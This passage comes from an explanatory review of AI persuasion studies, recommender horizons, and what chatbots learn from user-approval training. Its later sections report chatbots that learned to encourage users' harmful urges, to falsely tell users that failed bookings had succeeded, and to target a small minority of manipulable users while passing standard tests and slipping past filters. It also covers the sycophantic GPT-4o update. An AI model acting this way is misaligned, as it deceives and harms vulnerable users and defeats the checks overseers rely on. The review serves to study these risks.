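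The selected replies were also slightly less accurate. Among the open-source models, the share of claims that a fact-checking model rated accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. Other changes that made models more persuasive reduced accuracy much more. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had started out opposed. Almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

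The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A model that tries to produce many facts may run out of true ones. Listeners don't seem to hold false claims against it. In the contest with human persuaders, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. The Spokesman-Review reports that in the election experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

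### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion matters most if people act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to consider real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Signing required a name and email address. Talking with a model that urged them to sign raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

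The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. The information prompt was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters, who needed only encouragement.

In the contest with human persuaders, models also raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

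### Models with instructions to persuade

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade people. The results therefore show what models can do when asked to persuade, but nobody asks this of an assistant trained on approval. In Shah's terms, the experiments tested tools built to persuade, while any influence from approval training would be a side effect. The chat placement condition also can't show what a chatbot would do by default, because the chatbot had to describe every book neutrally.

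Some studies have looked at models that were not instructed to persuade. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) found that conversations with such models moved voters toward Joe Biden, whom the models tended to favour. *AI's hidden bias* (Yale University, 2026) describes a study in which chatbots' summaries of historical events shifted people's social and political opinions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) found that voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage points toward the model's own position. That is about a third of the effect in the large British experiments, though the studies differ too much for an exact comparison.

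So a model can influence people without being instructed to. But these models pushed everyone toward the models' own leanings. Training on approval might instead lead a model to agree with each user, which would leave opinions unchanged or strengthen them.

The experiment with the reward model is closer to approval training because it also selected replies based on how people had reacted to earlier ones. It shows that such selection can make a chatbot more persuasive even when nobody specifies which tactics to use. But the experiment rewarded changes in belief, and a thumbs-up may reward something quite different.

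Ordinary training can also affect a model's ability to persuade. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the two versions differed only in their training after pretraining. That training may have used user approval, but outsiders can't tell which part of the training caused the change.

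A chatbot's persuasiveness also depends on whether people know it was instructed to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who received no notice and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned little from the label. A third group also read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its goal, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

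People resisted more when they knew what the chatbot was trying to do, as Mercier would expect. The warning in the book experiment had a much smaller effect, perhaps because people defend a political opinion more readily than a choice of novel. An assistant trained on approval has no secret instructions to reveal, so its developer could at most tell users that it rewards replies they like. None of these experiments tested that kind of notice.

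The stakes were also low. Participants chose a cheap e-book, signed a petition or gave away part of a pound, and they could answer most of the political questions without consequences. No participant had to decide about surgery, savings or a marriage. People may think harder about such decisions, though they may also be more inclined to seek and follow advice.

Finally, the researchers paid people for their attention. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real campaigns. Effects measured in paid surveys can be much larger than those in real campaigns. The video in Chen and colleagues' experiment had an effect of 13.5 percentage points, whereas Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of zero on votes in real campaigns. Part of that difference arises because opinions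 on policies are easier to influence than votes, and because the survey asked for opinions right after the video. But part of it probably arises because the participants had agreed to watch.

Comparing a chatbot with a video in the same survey is more reliable than using either figure alone, since participants were paid in both cases. Outside a survey, the video can play before something people want to watch, while a political chatbot needs people who are willing to talk to it for ten minutes.

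## Does looking only one step ahead explain why recommenders have had little influence?

Recommenders may have had little influence partly because they look only one step ahead, and not just because their catalogues are limited. To give someone a new taste, a feed would usually have to show things the person doesn't like yet and get fewer clicks for a while. A system optimized only for the next click gains nothing by doing this. If this explains why recommenders have changed people so little, it matters whether assistants also look only one step ahead.

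### One step and many steps

Let s be everything a system knows about a user at some moment, a the item it shows or the reply it writes, and r₀ the reward that follows at once, such as a click or a thumbs-up. A myopic system picks the action a that maximizes

E[r₀ | s, a],

the expected immediate reward. A many-step system picks a course of action that maximizes

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of later steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much those later rewards count. With γ = 0 the two objectives are the same. With γ = 0.9, a click ten steps from now is worth about 35% of a click today.

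Suppose item A gets an average of 0.6 clicks per showing. Item B gets only 0.5 the first time, but it shifts the user's taste, so it gets 0.8 each time afterwards. Over five rounds, A gets 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 clicks and B gets 0.5 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.7. A myopic system compares 0.6 with 0.5 and shows A in every round. A system that counts all five rounds shows B, as long as the discount factor γ is above about 0.34.

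Real tastes probably change more slowly than that. If the feed had to show B 200 times before B began to get 0.8 clicks per showing, it would lose 20 clicks and need another 100 showings to recover them. Only a system that looks more than 300 showings ahead would gain from switching to B. With γ = 0.9, a click 200 steps away counts for less than a billionth of a click today, so many systems with a multi-step objective would still show A.

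A myopic system can still shift tastes by accident. Suppose item C earns 0.7 right away, the alternative earns 0.6, and seeing C makes the user fonder of it. The system will show C because it earns more immediately, and the user's taste will shift even though the objective doesn't reward that shift. Something similar may happen on X. Its ranking formula rewards immediate reactions, including following an account, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. The formula counts the follow once, but Gauthier and colleagues found that new follows kept changing what people saw even after they returned to a chronological feed.

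### How far ahead recommenders look

Most recommenders look only one step ahead, or not much further. Companies typically optimize them for immediate feedback such as clicks, according to *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026). But for years, some large platforms have optimized over longer horizons.

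Facebook replaced a notification system that looked only one step ahead with one that also counts later rewards, as *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) explains. The old system predicted whether someone would click on a notification and whether it would lead to a meaningful interaction, then filtered notifications by a weighted sum of those predictions. It missed any benefit that appeared long after the decision. The new system estimates the total discounted reward to expect after sending a notification, Q(send), and after dropping it, Q(drop). It sends the notification if Q(send) exceeds Q(drop) by enough. The rewards come from activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. For people who manage Facebook pages, the training data covered several weeks.

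Gauci and colleagues report that the new system significantly increased activity for certain types of notification. The system looks many steps ahead and is in real use, and it could plausibly learn to get people into the habit of opening the app. But it only decides whether to send each notification. It doesn't write the notification or choose the posts the person reads afterwards.

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube model that had more to choose from, with millions of videos. Its training credited each video it picked with the rewards of the next 4 to 10 hours. That is long enough to learn which videos start an evening of viewing, but too short to reward the model for changing a user's taste over months. The model was also one of many that proposed candidates, and a separate ranking model decided what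 users saw.

The training method made the model even less likely to give up clicks now to shape users' tastes and get more clicks later. The model learned from logs, so the credit for a video depended on what older recommenders had shown after it. To keep the estimates stable, Chen and colleagues left out the corrections for how the new model's later choices would differ. Suppose the older recommenders had usually shown item B once and then gone back to A. B would be credited with 0.5 + 4 × 0.6 = 2.9 clicks, compared with 3.0 for A, so the model would learn to recommend A. Matveev and colleagues restored several of the missing corrections and raised the estimated reward per session on a large set of music-listening logs, but they did not test the method on live users.

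One improvement to YouTube's training method raised viewing time by 0.85%. But both versions tested used the same 4-to-10-hour reward, so the result can't show how much the longer horizon contributed. YouTube also tested each improvement against the previous version, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against adding the gains together.

The Chinese video app Kuaishou went further and trained directly on how soon people come back. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, set out to minimize

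T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …,

where T₁ is the time between the end of a user's first session and the start of the next, T₂ is the gap after that, and so on. This objective has no fixed end, so in principle it rewards any lasting change that brings people back sooner. But the system's only action is to set eight weights in the ranking formula for each request, while other models still supply the predictions of immediate reactions. It can decide that likes should count for more with a certain user, but it can't choose a video for its effect on that user's taste.

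Kuaishou's method made people open the app 0.45% more often and increased the number of daily users by 0.2%, compared with an older way of searching for good weights. Cai and colleagues also tested the effect of looking further ahead, using a simulator built from the logs of a short-video service. A simplified version of the method that considered only the next return brought simulated users back after 2.001 days on average. When the same version also gave weight to later returns (γ = 0.9), they came back after 1.961 days, or 2% sooner.

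Most companies that care about the long term now use a simpler method, which keeps the one-step choice but adds a forecast of later behaviour to the score. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* that Pinterest does this because return visits are rare and delayed, and it is hard to tell which recommendation caused them. The team therefore looked for behaviour within a session that predicts a return. They found that people who saved images and explored related ones in depth were more likely to come back. Glancing at many different topics predicted a lower chance of return, after adjusting for how much each person had seen. Pinterest now trains on such signals in its home feed, search and notifications.

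Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these signals are correlations. People who save a lot of images may be people who would have come back anyway, so a recommender that gets others to save more may not bring them back.

*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix ranker whose training gives more weight to the kinds of viewing that tend to precede continued use of the service. Full reinforcement learning did better in early trials, but the team put it off because of its cost. In a four-week test on about a tenth of Netflix's traffic, the new ranker raised the company's core metric by 0.006%.

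A forecast of this kind makes a recommender somewhat less myopic. If a documentary gives many viewers a lasting interest in documentaries that brings them back more often, training may favour recommending it, without any planning. Engineers also extend the horizon when they test several versions of a ranker for weeks and keep the one that brings the most people back. Such tests are in effect a slow search over many steps, even if each version looks only one step ahead.

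Most recommenders look only one step ahead, and those that look further offer a rough test of whether this explains the weak record. If a short horizon were all that stopped recommenders from profitably changing their users, the systems with longer horizons should have made large gains, but the gains at YouTube and Kuaishou were below 1%. People may be hard to change, or choosing eight weights may be too crude a way to change them. The companies can't tell which, because they measured activity rather than tastes or opinions. They also started from systems that years of tuning had already improved, which left less to gain.

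### Simulated users whose tastes can change

Simulations can compare short and long horizons while everything else stays the same. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Stuart Russell co-authored, describes one such simulation. It represents each user's taste and each item as a direction on a circle, and an item gets more engagement the closer its direction is to the user's. Over time, users drift toward tastes that they expect the recommender to serve well, an assumption taken from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. Users in some parts of the circle choose more predictably, and a recommender can get more engagement from them there. This gives it an incentive to move users toward those parts, as Russell had described in his book.

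The team trained two recommenders with the same learning algorithm, one that looked only one step ahead and one that looked many steps ahead. The team then judged the items users had chosen against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | By tastes at the time | By original tastes | By tastes after random recommendations |
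|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Many-step | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Many-step, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that looked many steps ahead earned 31% more engagement than the one that looked only one step ahead. It did so by moving users to a part of the circle where they enjoyed items that would have been worthless to them at the start. When penalized for such shifts, it earned 30% less engagement, but users chose items that also suited their original tastes.

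Carroll and colleagues say they chose the setup so that a system planning many steps ahead would act on its incentive to change people. The simulation therefore shows that a longer horizon can produce this behaviour, but not how often it would on a real platform. They also trained a model to predict the shifts using only logs of what users saw and chose. Its estimates differed from the true values, sometimes by a lot, but they still ranked the penalized system as safer than the unpenalized one. They propose that platforms run such a check before releasing a new algorithm.

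The myopic recommender's results make it harder to explain the weak record by myopia. It pushed simulated users in the same direction as the many-step system, only less far, and the items they ended up choosing were worth about a third as much by their original tastes. If real people were as easy to change as these simulated users, myopic feeds would have changed them a great deal by accident. Myopia can explain the small effects only if something else is also true, for example that tastes change slowly, or that they change only when a feed keeps showing people things they don't yet like. The experiments on real feeds can't settle this because they hardly measured tastes.

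### How far ahead assistants look

The standard training of assistants on human ratings optimizes only one step ahead, as recommender feeds do. Since 2025, researchers have put much work into training on whole conversations instead.

A system that trains this way needs a conversation partner, usually another language model. *MIMESIS* (2026) first trains a simulated user and then freezes it. The assistant and the simulated user take turns until the conversation ends, and the conversation earns a reward based on how well the assistant did its task. The researchers run several conversations for each task, and training makes the assistant's replies from the better ones more likely.

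Training has to divide the reward at the end of a conversation among its turns. Suppose an assistant asks a slightly annoying question in its first turn, uses the answer to fix the user's phone in its third, and then earns a reward of 1. Training on immediate rewards alone would give the question no credit. *UserRL* (2025) tests several alternatives, including giving every turn equal credit and crediting each turn with all later rewards, discounted by how far away they are. With γ = 0.9, the discounted version would give the question a credit of 0.9² = 0.81. The question resembles item B because it annoys the user now but leads to a better result later. An assistant trained this way can therefore learn to accept a worse response from the user now in order to get better ones later, although so far researchers mostly want it to do this to find out what the user needs.

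*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) also describes a setting in which the assistant is rewarded only for the outcome of the conversation, such as resolving the user's problem. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, object that a single final reward gives the same credit to a good question, a mistake and the later repair of that mistake. They add credit for how the user reacts in the next message. In customer-service tasks for a telephone company, where the method helped most, a smaller model lost the gain when they shuffled which reactions counted as good or bad, so the reactions evidently contained useful information. But the method also brings back a reward for pleasing the user right away, alongside the reward for solving the problem.

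*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) presents a program that uses a person's past ratings to estimate how satisfied that person would be with a particular reply. It is meant for comparing models. If a developer used it as a reward, the assistant would be optimizing only one step ahead, for what that person is already known to like.

None of these horizons extends beyond the end of the conversation. Optimizing for return visits would extend them, and companies do track those visits. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI writes that it cares less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, and that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. It presents return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and doesn't describe them there as a reward in training. But people may return because the assistant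 flattered them as well as because it solved their problem, and return visits could still influence the product if OpenAI prefers versions of the model that bring more people back.

In their published methods, assistants look ahead by between one reply and one conversation, which is usually no further than YouTube's 4 to 10 hours. This supports the optimist's view, because if a short horizon kept feeds from shaping their users' tastes over months, it should do the same for today's assistants.

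### Approval that pays at once

A system that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to change a user for later gain, but it still has an incentive to win approval now. Suppose flattery gets an average approval of 0.8 and candour gets 0.6. The system will learn to flatter, because flattery gets more approval immediately and requires no planning. Researchers have trained models that learned to manipulate users in conversations of only one or two turns. Looking only one step ahead may therefore explain part of why recommenders have had little influence, and still not protect people who use assistants.

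A real example is the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively supportive. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes this to having "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considering how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

A feed that looks only one step ahead also favors whatever brings an immediate reward, including clickbait. But its reward comes from a different user action than a chatbot's. Users click before reading a post, so a system that maximizes clicks gains nothing from the post's power to persuade. It gains most by matching users' existing tastes, which tends to leave those tastes unchanged. Users give a thumbs-up after reading a reply. If the reply persuades a man that his business plan is sound, and he approves of the reply for that reason, the chatbot is rewarded for changing his opinion within a single step. The contrast is imperfect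 because feeds also count likes and watch time, which come during or after viewing, but a feed still can't write praise tailored to his plan.

Developers could cure flattery by training on a longer horizon if flattery eventually disappoints people. Suppose flattery earns 0.8 at first, but 0.5 in each later round because the user has discovered that the advice was bad. Over five rounds, flattery earns 0.8 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.8 and candour earns 3.0, so a many-step learner chooses candour.

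If the user never makes that discovery, flattery earns 4.0 over the same five rounds and still earns the most. Looking further ahead can then make matters worse. Suppose an assistant could encourage a user to distrust his friends' advice, which earns 0.7 in the first round and 0.95 in each later round, once he relies on the assistant more. A one-step learner would choose flattery, which earns 0.8 in the first round, but a learner that counts all five rounds would encourage the distrust, for a total of 0.7 + 4 × 0.95 = 4.5.

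Whether training with a longer horizon helps depends on how soon the user finds out that the advice was bad and whether he blames the assistant. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet will notice a wrong formula within minutes, so training on the whole conversation could penalize the mistake. Someone who puts his savings into a friend's restaurant may not learn that the plan was poor until two years after the conversation he gave a thumbs-up.

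## What does an assistant learn when it is trained on its users' approval?

An assistant can learn to flatter without planning ahead, because flattery can earn approval within a single reply. Training on approval might only add extra exclamation marks, or it might produce a model that encourages an addict to relapse. Researchers have trained models on the approval of simulated users, and Meta and OpenAI have done so with real users.

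### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Carroll also led the simulation of recommenders whose users' tastes drift. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely.

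In each round of training, the chatbot talked with a batch of users, and the simulator estimated how satisfied each one would be. The most satisfying conversations counted as thumbs-up and the least satisfying as thumbs-down. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), which later adapted these experiments, describes a round as 160 conversations, with the top ten and bottom ten used for training. Training made replies like those in the top ten more likely and replies like those in the bottom ten less likely. The next round used the updated chatbot. Conversations had only one or two turns, so the chatbot had little chance to accept a bad rating now for a better one later.

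The table shows the four settings and what the chatbot learned in each.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as drug use or violence | Encourage the urge, and even advise on how to act on it |
| Booking | The chatbot's booking tool fails, which the user can't see | Say that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
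| Risky acts | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | A user asks a question that reveals their opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the chatbot had behaved well in most conversations, though it already agreed too readily with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large.

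In the therapy and politics settings, the user already had a wish or an opinion, and the chatbot earned approval by backing it. In the other two settings, it earned approval by changing what the user did. For example, it might ask a user who wanted to fly to New York whether they were sure about going in such weather. The training did not reward persuasion itself, only user satisfaction. Approval training can therefore teach a model to influence people as well as agree with them, at least when their plans make a good rating less likely.

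### Two users in a hundred

Many people would give a thumbs-down to a chatbot that encouraged them to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in therapy talk into two groups, calling users "gameable" if harmful replies could win their approval. The chatbot received background notes that described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on it, and the others as independent.

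Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated into giving approval, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It did the same in a version of the experiment whose notes didn't describe anyone as gullible.

A made-up example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose candid advice earns an average approval of 0.7 from most users but 0.3 from gameable ones, and encouragement earns 0.2 and 0.9. With 2% of users gameable, the average approval is

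- 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.692 if the chatbot is candid with everyone,
- 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.214 if it encourages everyone,
- 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.704 if it encourages only the gameable users.

Singling out the gameable users raises the average by only 0.012, so a company that watched overall satisfaction might not notice. But within a conversation with a gameable user, encouragement scores 0.6 higher than candour, and the text contains clues about which kind of user it is. Groff's objection that any gain from changing people would be lost in noise is therefore weaker here than for feeds.

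Training on hired raters gives a model less opportunity to do this. Williams and colleagues point out that the model usually has no information about the rater who will judge a reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Users, by contrast, reveal a lot about themselves in what they write.

### Filters and tests that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. They mixed in examples from ordinary safety training, but this reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. They also tried having GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training.

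The filter often helped. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead talked users out of booking, which the filter was worse at detecting. In therapy talk and politics, the filter detected harmful replies well and removed many of them, but the chatbot still became harmful because it learned from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

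Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to reveal the change. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently than it had before training. This makes sense, because a chatbot that misbehaves only with certain users will pass a test whose questions don't resemble what those users write. Extra safety training improved the therapy chatbot's scores without making it much safer in therapy conversations.

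The researchers also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning privately before it answered. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation.

### How far can simulated users be trusted?

Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated ratings don't represent real users in every setting. They call the setting about risky acts unrealistic, because simulated users who tried the harmful act had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. They argue that a small minority of users who reward harmful replies is enough for a chatbot to learn to give them, and that some real people plausibly do reward such replies.

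That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many such people there are or how clearly their messages identify them. Real approval is also scarce. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand replies, a million replies would get about 20 hearts from a 2% minority if they gave hearts as often as everyone else. That is very little to learn from, although a service that sends a billion replies would collect 20,000.

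In a follow-up, Eshuijs and colleagues found that the result depends on the model and the setting. They trained 11 chat models of various sizes in three settings (therapy talk, risky acts and politics), again with simulated users, half of whom were gameable. Their method compared five replies to the same message, so a model could learn only behaviour it already showed fairly often. The earlier method picked the best of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply was more likely to be rewarded.

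Larger models learned less harmful behaviour than smaller ones in therapy conversations, but more in the other two settings. In one example, a Llama model told an aspiring fashion model who was considering smoking to stay thin that she would be "a fool not to try", but it offered a stressed new parent healthier ways to relax.

To explain the reversal, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the setting about risky acts step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the models they were therapists removed much of the larger models' disadvantage. Larger models seemed better at responding to an explicit reason for caution, but also better at detecting from someone's writing style that the person wanted validation.

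Safety training also mattered, since two mid-sized models without it became about as harmful in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models. A model's behaviour before it was trained on user approval poorly predicted what it would learn. One model showed no sign of targeting gameable users at the start but ended up worse than two smaller models from the same family.

These experiments repeat the main result with other models, though not with much newer ones. All 11 models date from 2023 or 2024, and even the largest is far smaller than leading commercial models. Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for models of that size. They also report that a second language model often disagreed with the simulated users' ratings.

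### What hearts taught Meta's chatbot

Meta trained a chatbot on heart reactions from real users, and it learned something much milder. Han and colleagues report that the chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. With the highest weight on hearts, it also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had received hearts twice as often as average. The chatbot learned to say goodbye before the conversation was over, and it answered one user's gibberish with a series of farewells.

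The chatbot ended conversations too early, which suggests it had not become a skilled manipulator. But the team looked for changes by measuring how positive the replies sounded and by reading examples, and it acknowledged that this could miss subtle changes. It could easily have missed harmful replies to a few vulnerable users. Such users may be more common in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where the number of hearts rose most.

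As the weight on hearts went up, the helpfulness score fell by 4% and then by 16%. Safety scores also fell, even though safety was part of the reward. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the model that predicted hearts sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals.

Even training a chatbot to sound friendlier can make it less reliable. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training raised the rate of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and by about 11 when the user had stated a belief.

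### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of approval training going wrong in a real product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data.

OpenAI reported that its automated tests before the release generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks included no test for it. The company decided to trust the users' reaction over the testers' doubts.

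The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone the next day. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

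An optimist can point out that OpenAI noticed the flaw within days and reversed it, whereas recommender feeds ran for years before anyone understood what they were doing. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems as grounds to stop a release, even when user tests look good.

But the flawed version had scored better on approval ratings and in the comparison with real users that was supposed to catch such mistakes. People noticed the problem because the flattery was crude and reached everyone at once. If the model had flattered only 2% of users, fewer people would have complained, and the satisfaction figures could have looked just as good. The quick reversal is therefore good evidence that a company can catch obvious flattery, but weak evidence that it would catch flattery targeted at a small group of users.

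The episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings either. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the problem.

### Does approval create flattery or only add to it?

Some sycophancy arises before a model is trained on preferences between replies. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared three open models before and after that stage, using versions their developers had published. After training on example answers alone, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

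*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only to predict text already leaned toward a claim in the user's question, and more so if the claim came from a professor. But they mostly kept their answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than the original model did.

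Approval isn't the only source of sycophancy, so removing it from training wouldn't make an assistant candid. However, the three models that Yang and colleagues tested learned from fixed, published datasets. A company that trains on its own users' ratings can repeat the training with each new version, as Williams and colleagues did in their simulations.

It also matters whose preferences go into the data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three collections of human choices between replies. It calculated a margin, which is how often people preferred the more validating reply minus how often they preferred the less validating one. A positive margin isn't always bad, because sometimes the user is right.

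| Source of the choices | All claims | Accurate factual claims | Unfounded moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 pp | +14.5 pp | +3.4 pp |
| Public votes between chatbots (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 pp | +14.2 pp | +23.4 pp |
| Raters in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 pp | +4.1 pp | −2.3 pp |

Unfounded moral claims here include mistaken judgments about other people. The overall preference for validation is weak, and in most cases the two replies were equally validating. But Chatbot Arena voters, whose votes are the closest of these collections to ordinary user approval, favoured validation most strongly in the last column, where it does the most harm. Their preference was also about twice as strong when the stakes were high as when they were low.

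The collections differ in their questions and replies as well as their raters, so the table can't show that ordinary users are worse judges. But it suggests that a developer can avoid much of the problem by choosing raters and questions carefully. Developers give up some of that control when they train an assistant directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### What Claude's users approved of

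In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful patterns in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They used language models to classify about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that no researcher had to read them. The models checked for what the paper calls disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or take over a personal decision.

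Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for decisions. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would involve severe distortion of beliefs. Moderate and severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

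Sharma and colleagues classified about 500,000 more conversations, all of which users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. A company that used these ratings as a reward without correcting for this pattern would risk making such conversations more common.

Ratings were lower than average when the conversation contained signs that the user had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgment. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and regretted it at once. But the classifier often identified these cases by the regret itself, so the low ratings are not surprising and don't show that people in general come to disapprove of such advice after acting on it.

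People who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave more thumbs-up than average. Someone who has just ended a friendship over an imagined conspiracy may be grateful for the assistant's help. For these users, asking for a rating only after they had acted wouldn't correct the reward.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Users who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. A person in distress might have welcomed any reply that took the problem seriously.

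Sharma and colleagues also directly tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, rather than to predict users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and let the reward model choose among growing numbers of answers. The share of disempowering replies among its choices hardly rose or fell as the number of answers grew. It should have risen if the model favoured such replies.

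The result is moderately reassuring because Anthropic's reward model didn't reproduce the preference in the thumbs data, although it didn't correct the problem either. The prompts were artificial, and the model that judged the answers was inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect.

### How companies use approval in 2026

A *Wall Street Journal* article quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* says that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. But early versions trained heavily on these choices did not improve much on OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning.

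Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took account of users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can now choose a friendlier style or adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. This lets people who want warmth have it without imposing it on everyone, but it doesn't ensure that a warm assistant will tell them when they are wrong.

User feedback can also help a company find mistakes. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), it made 37% fewer inaccurate claims in them than an earlier model. The test measured the accuracy of the new replies rather than whether users liked them.

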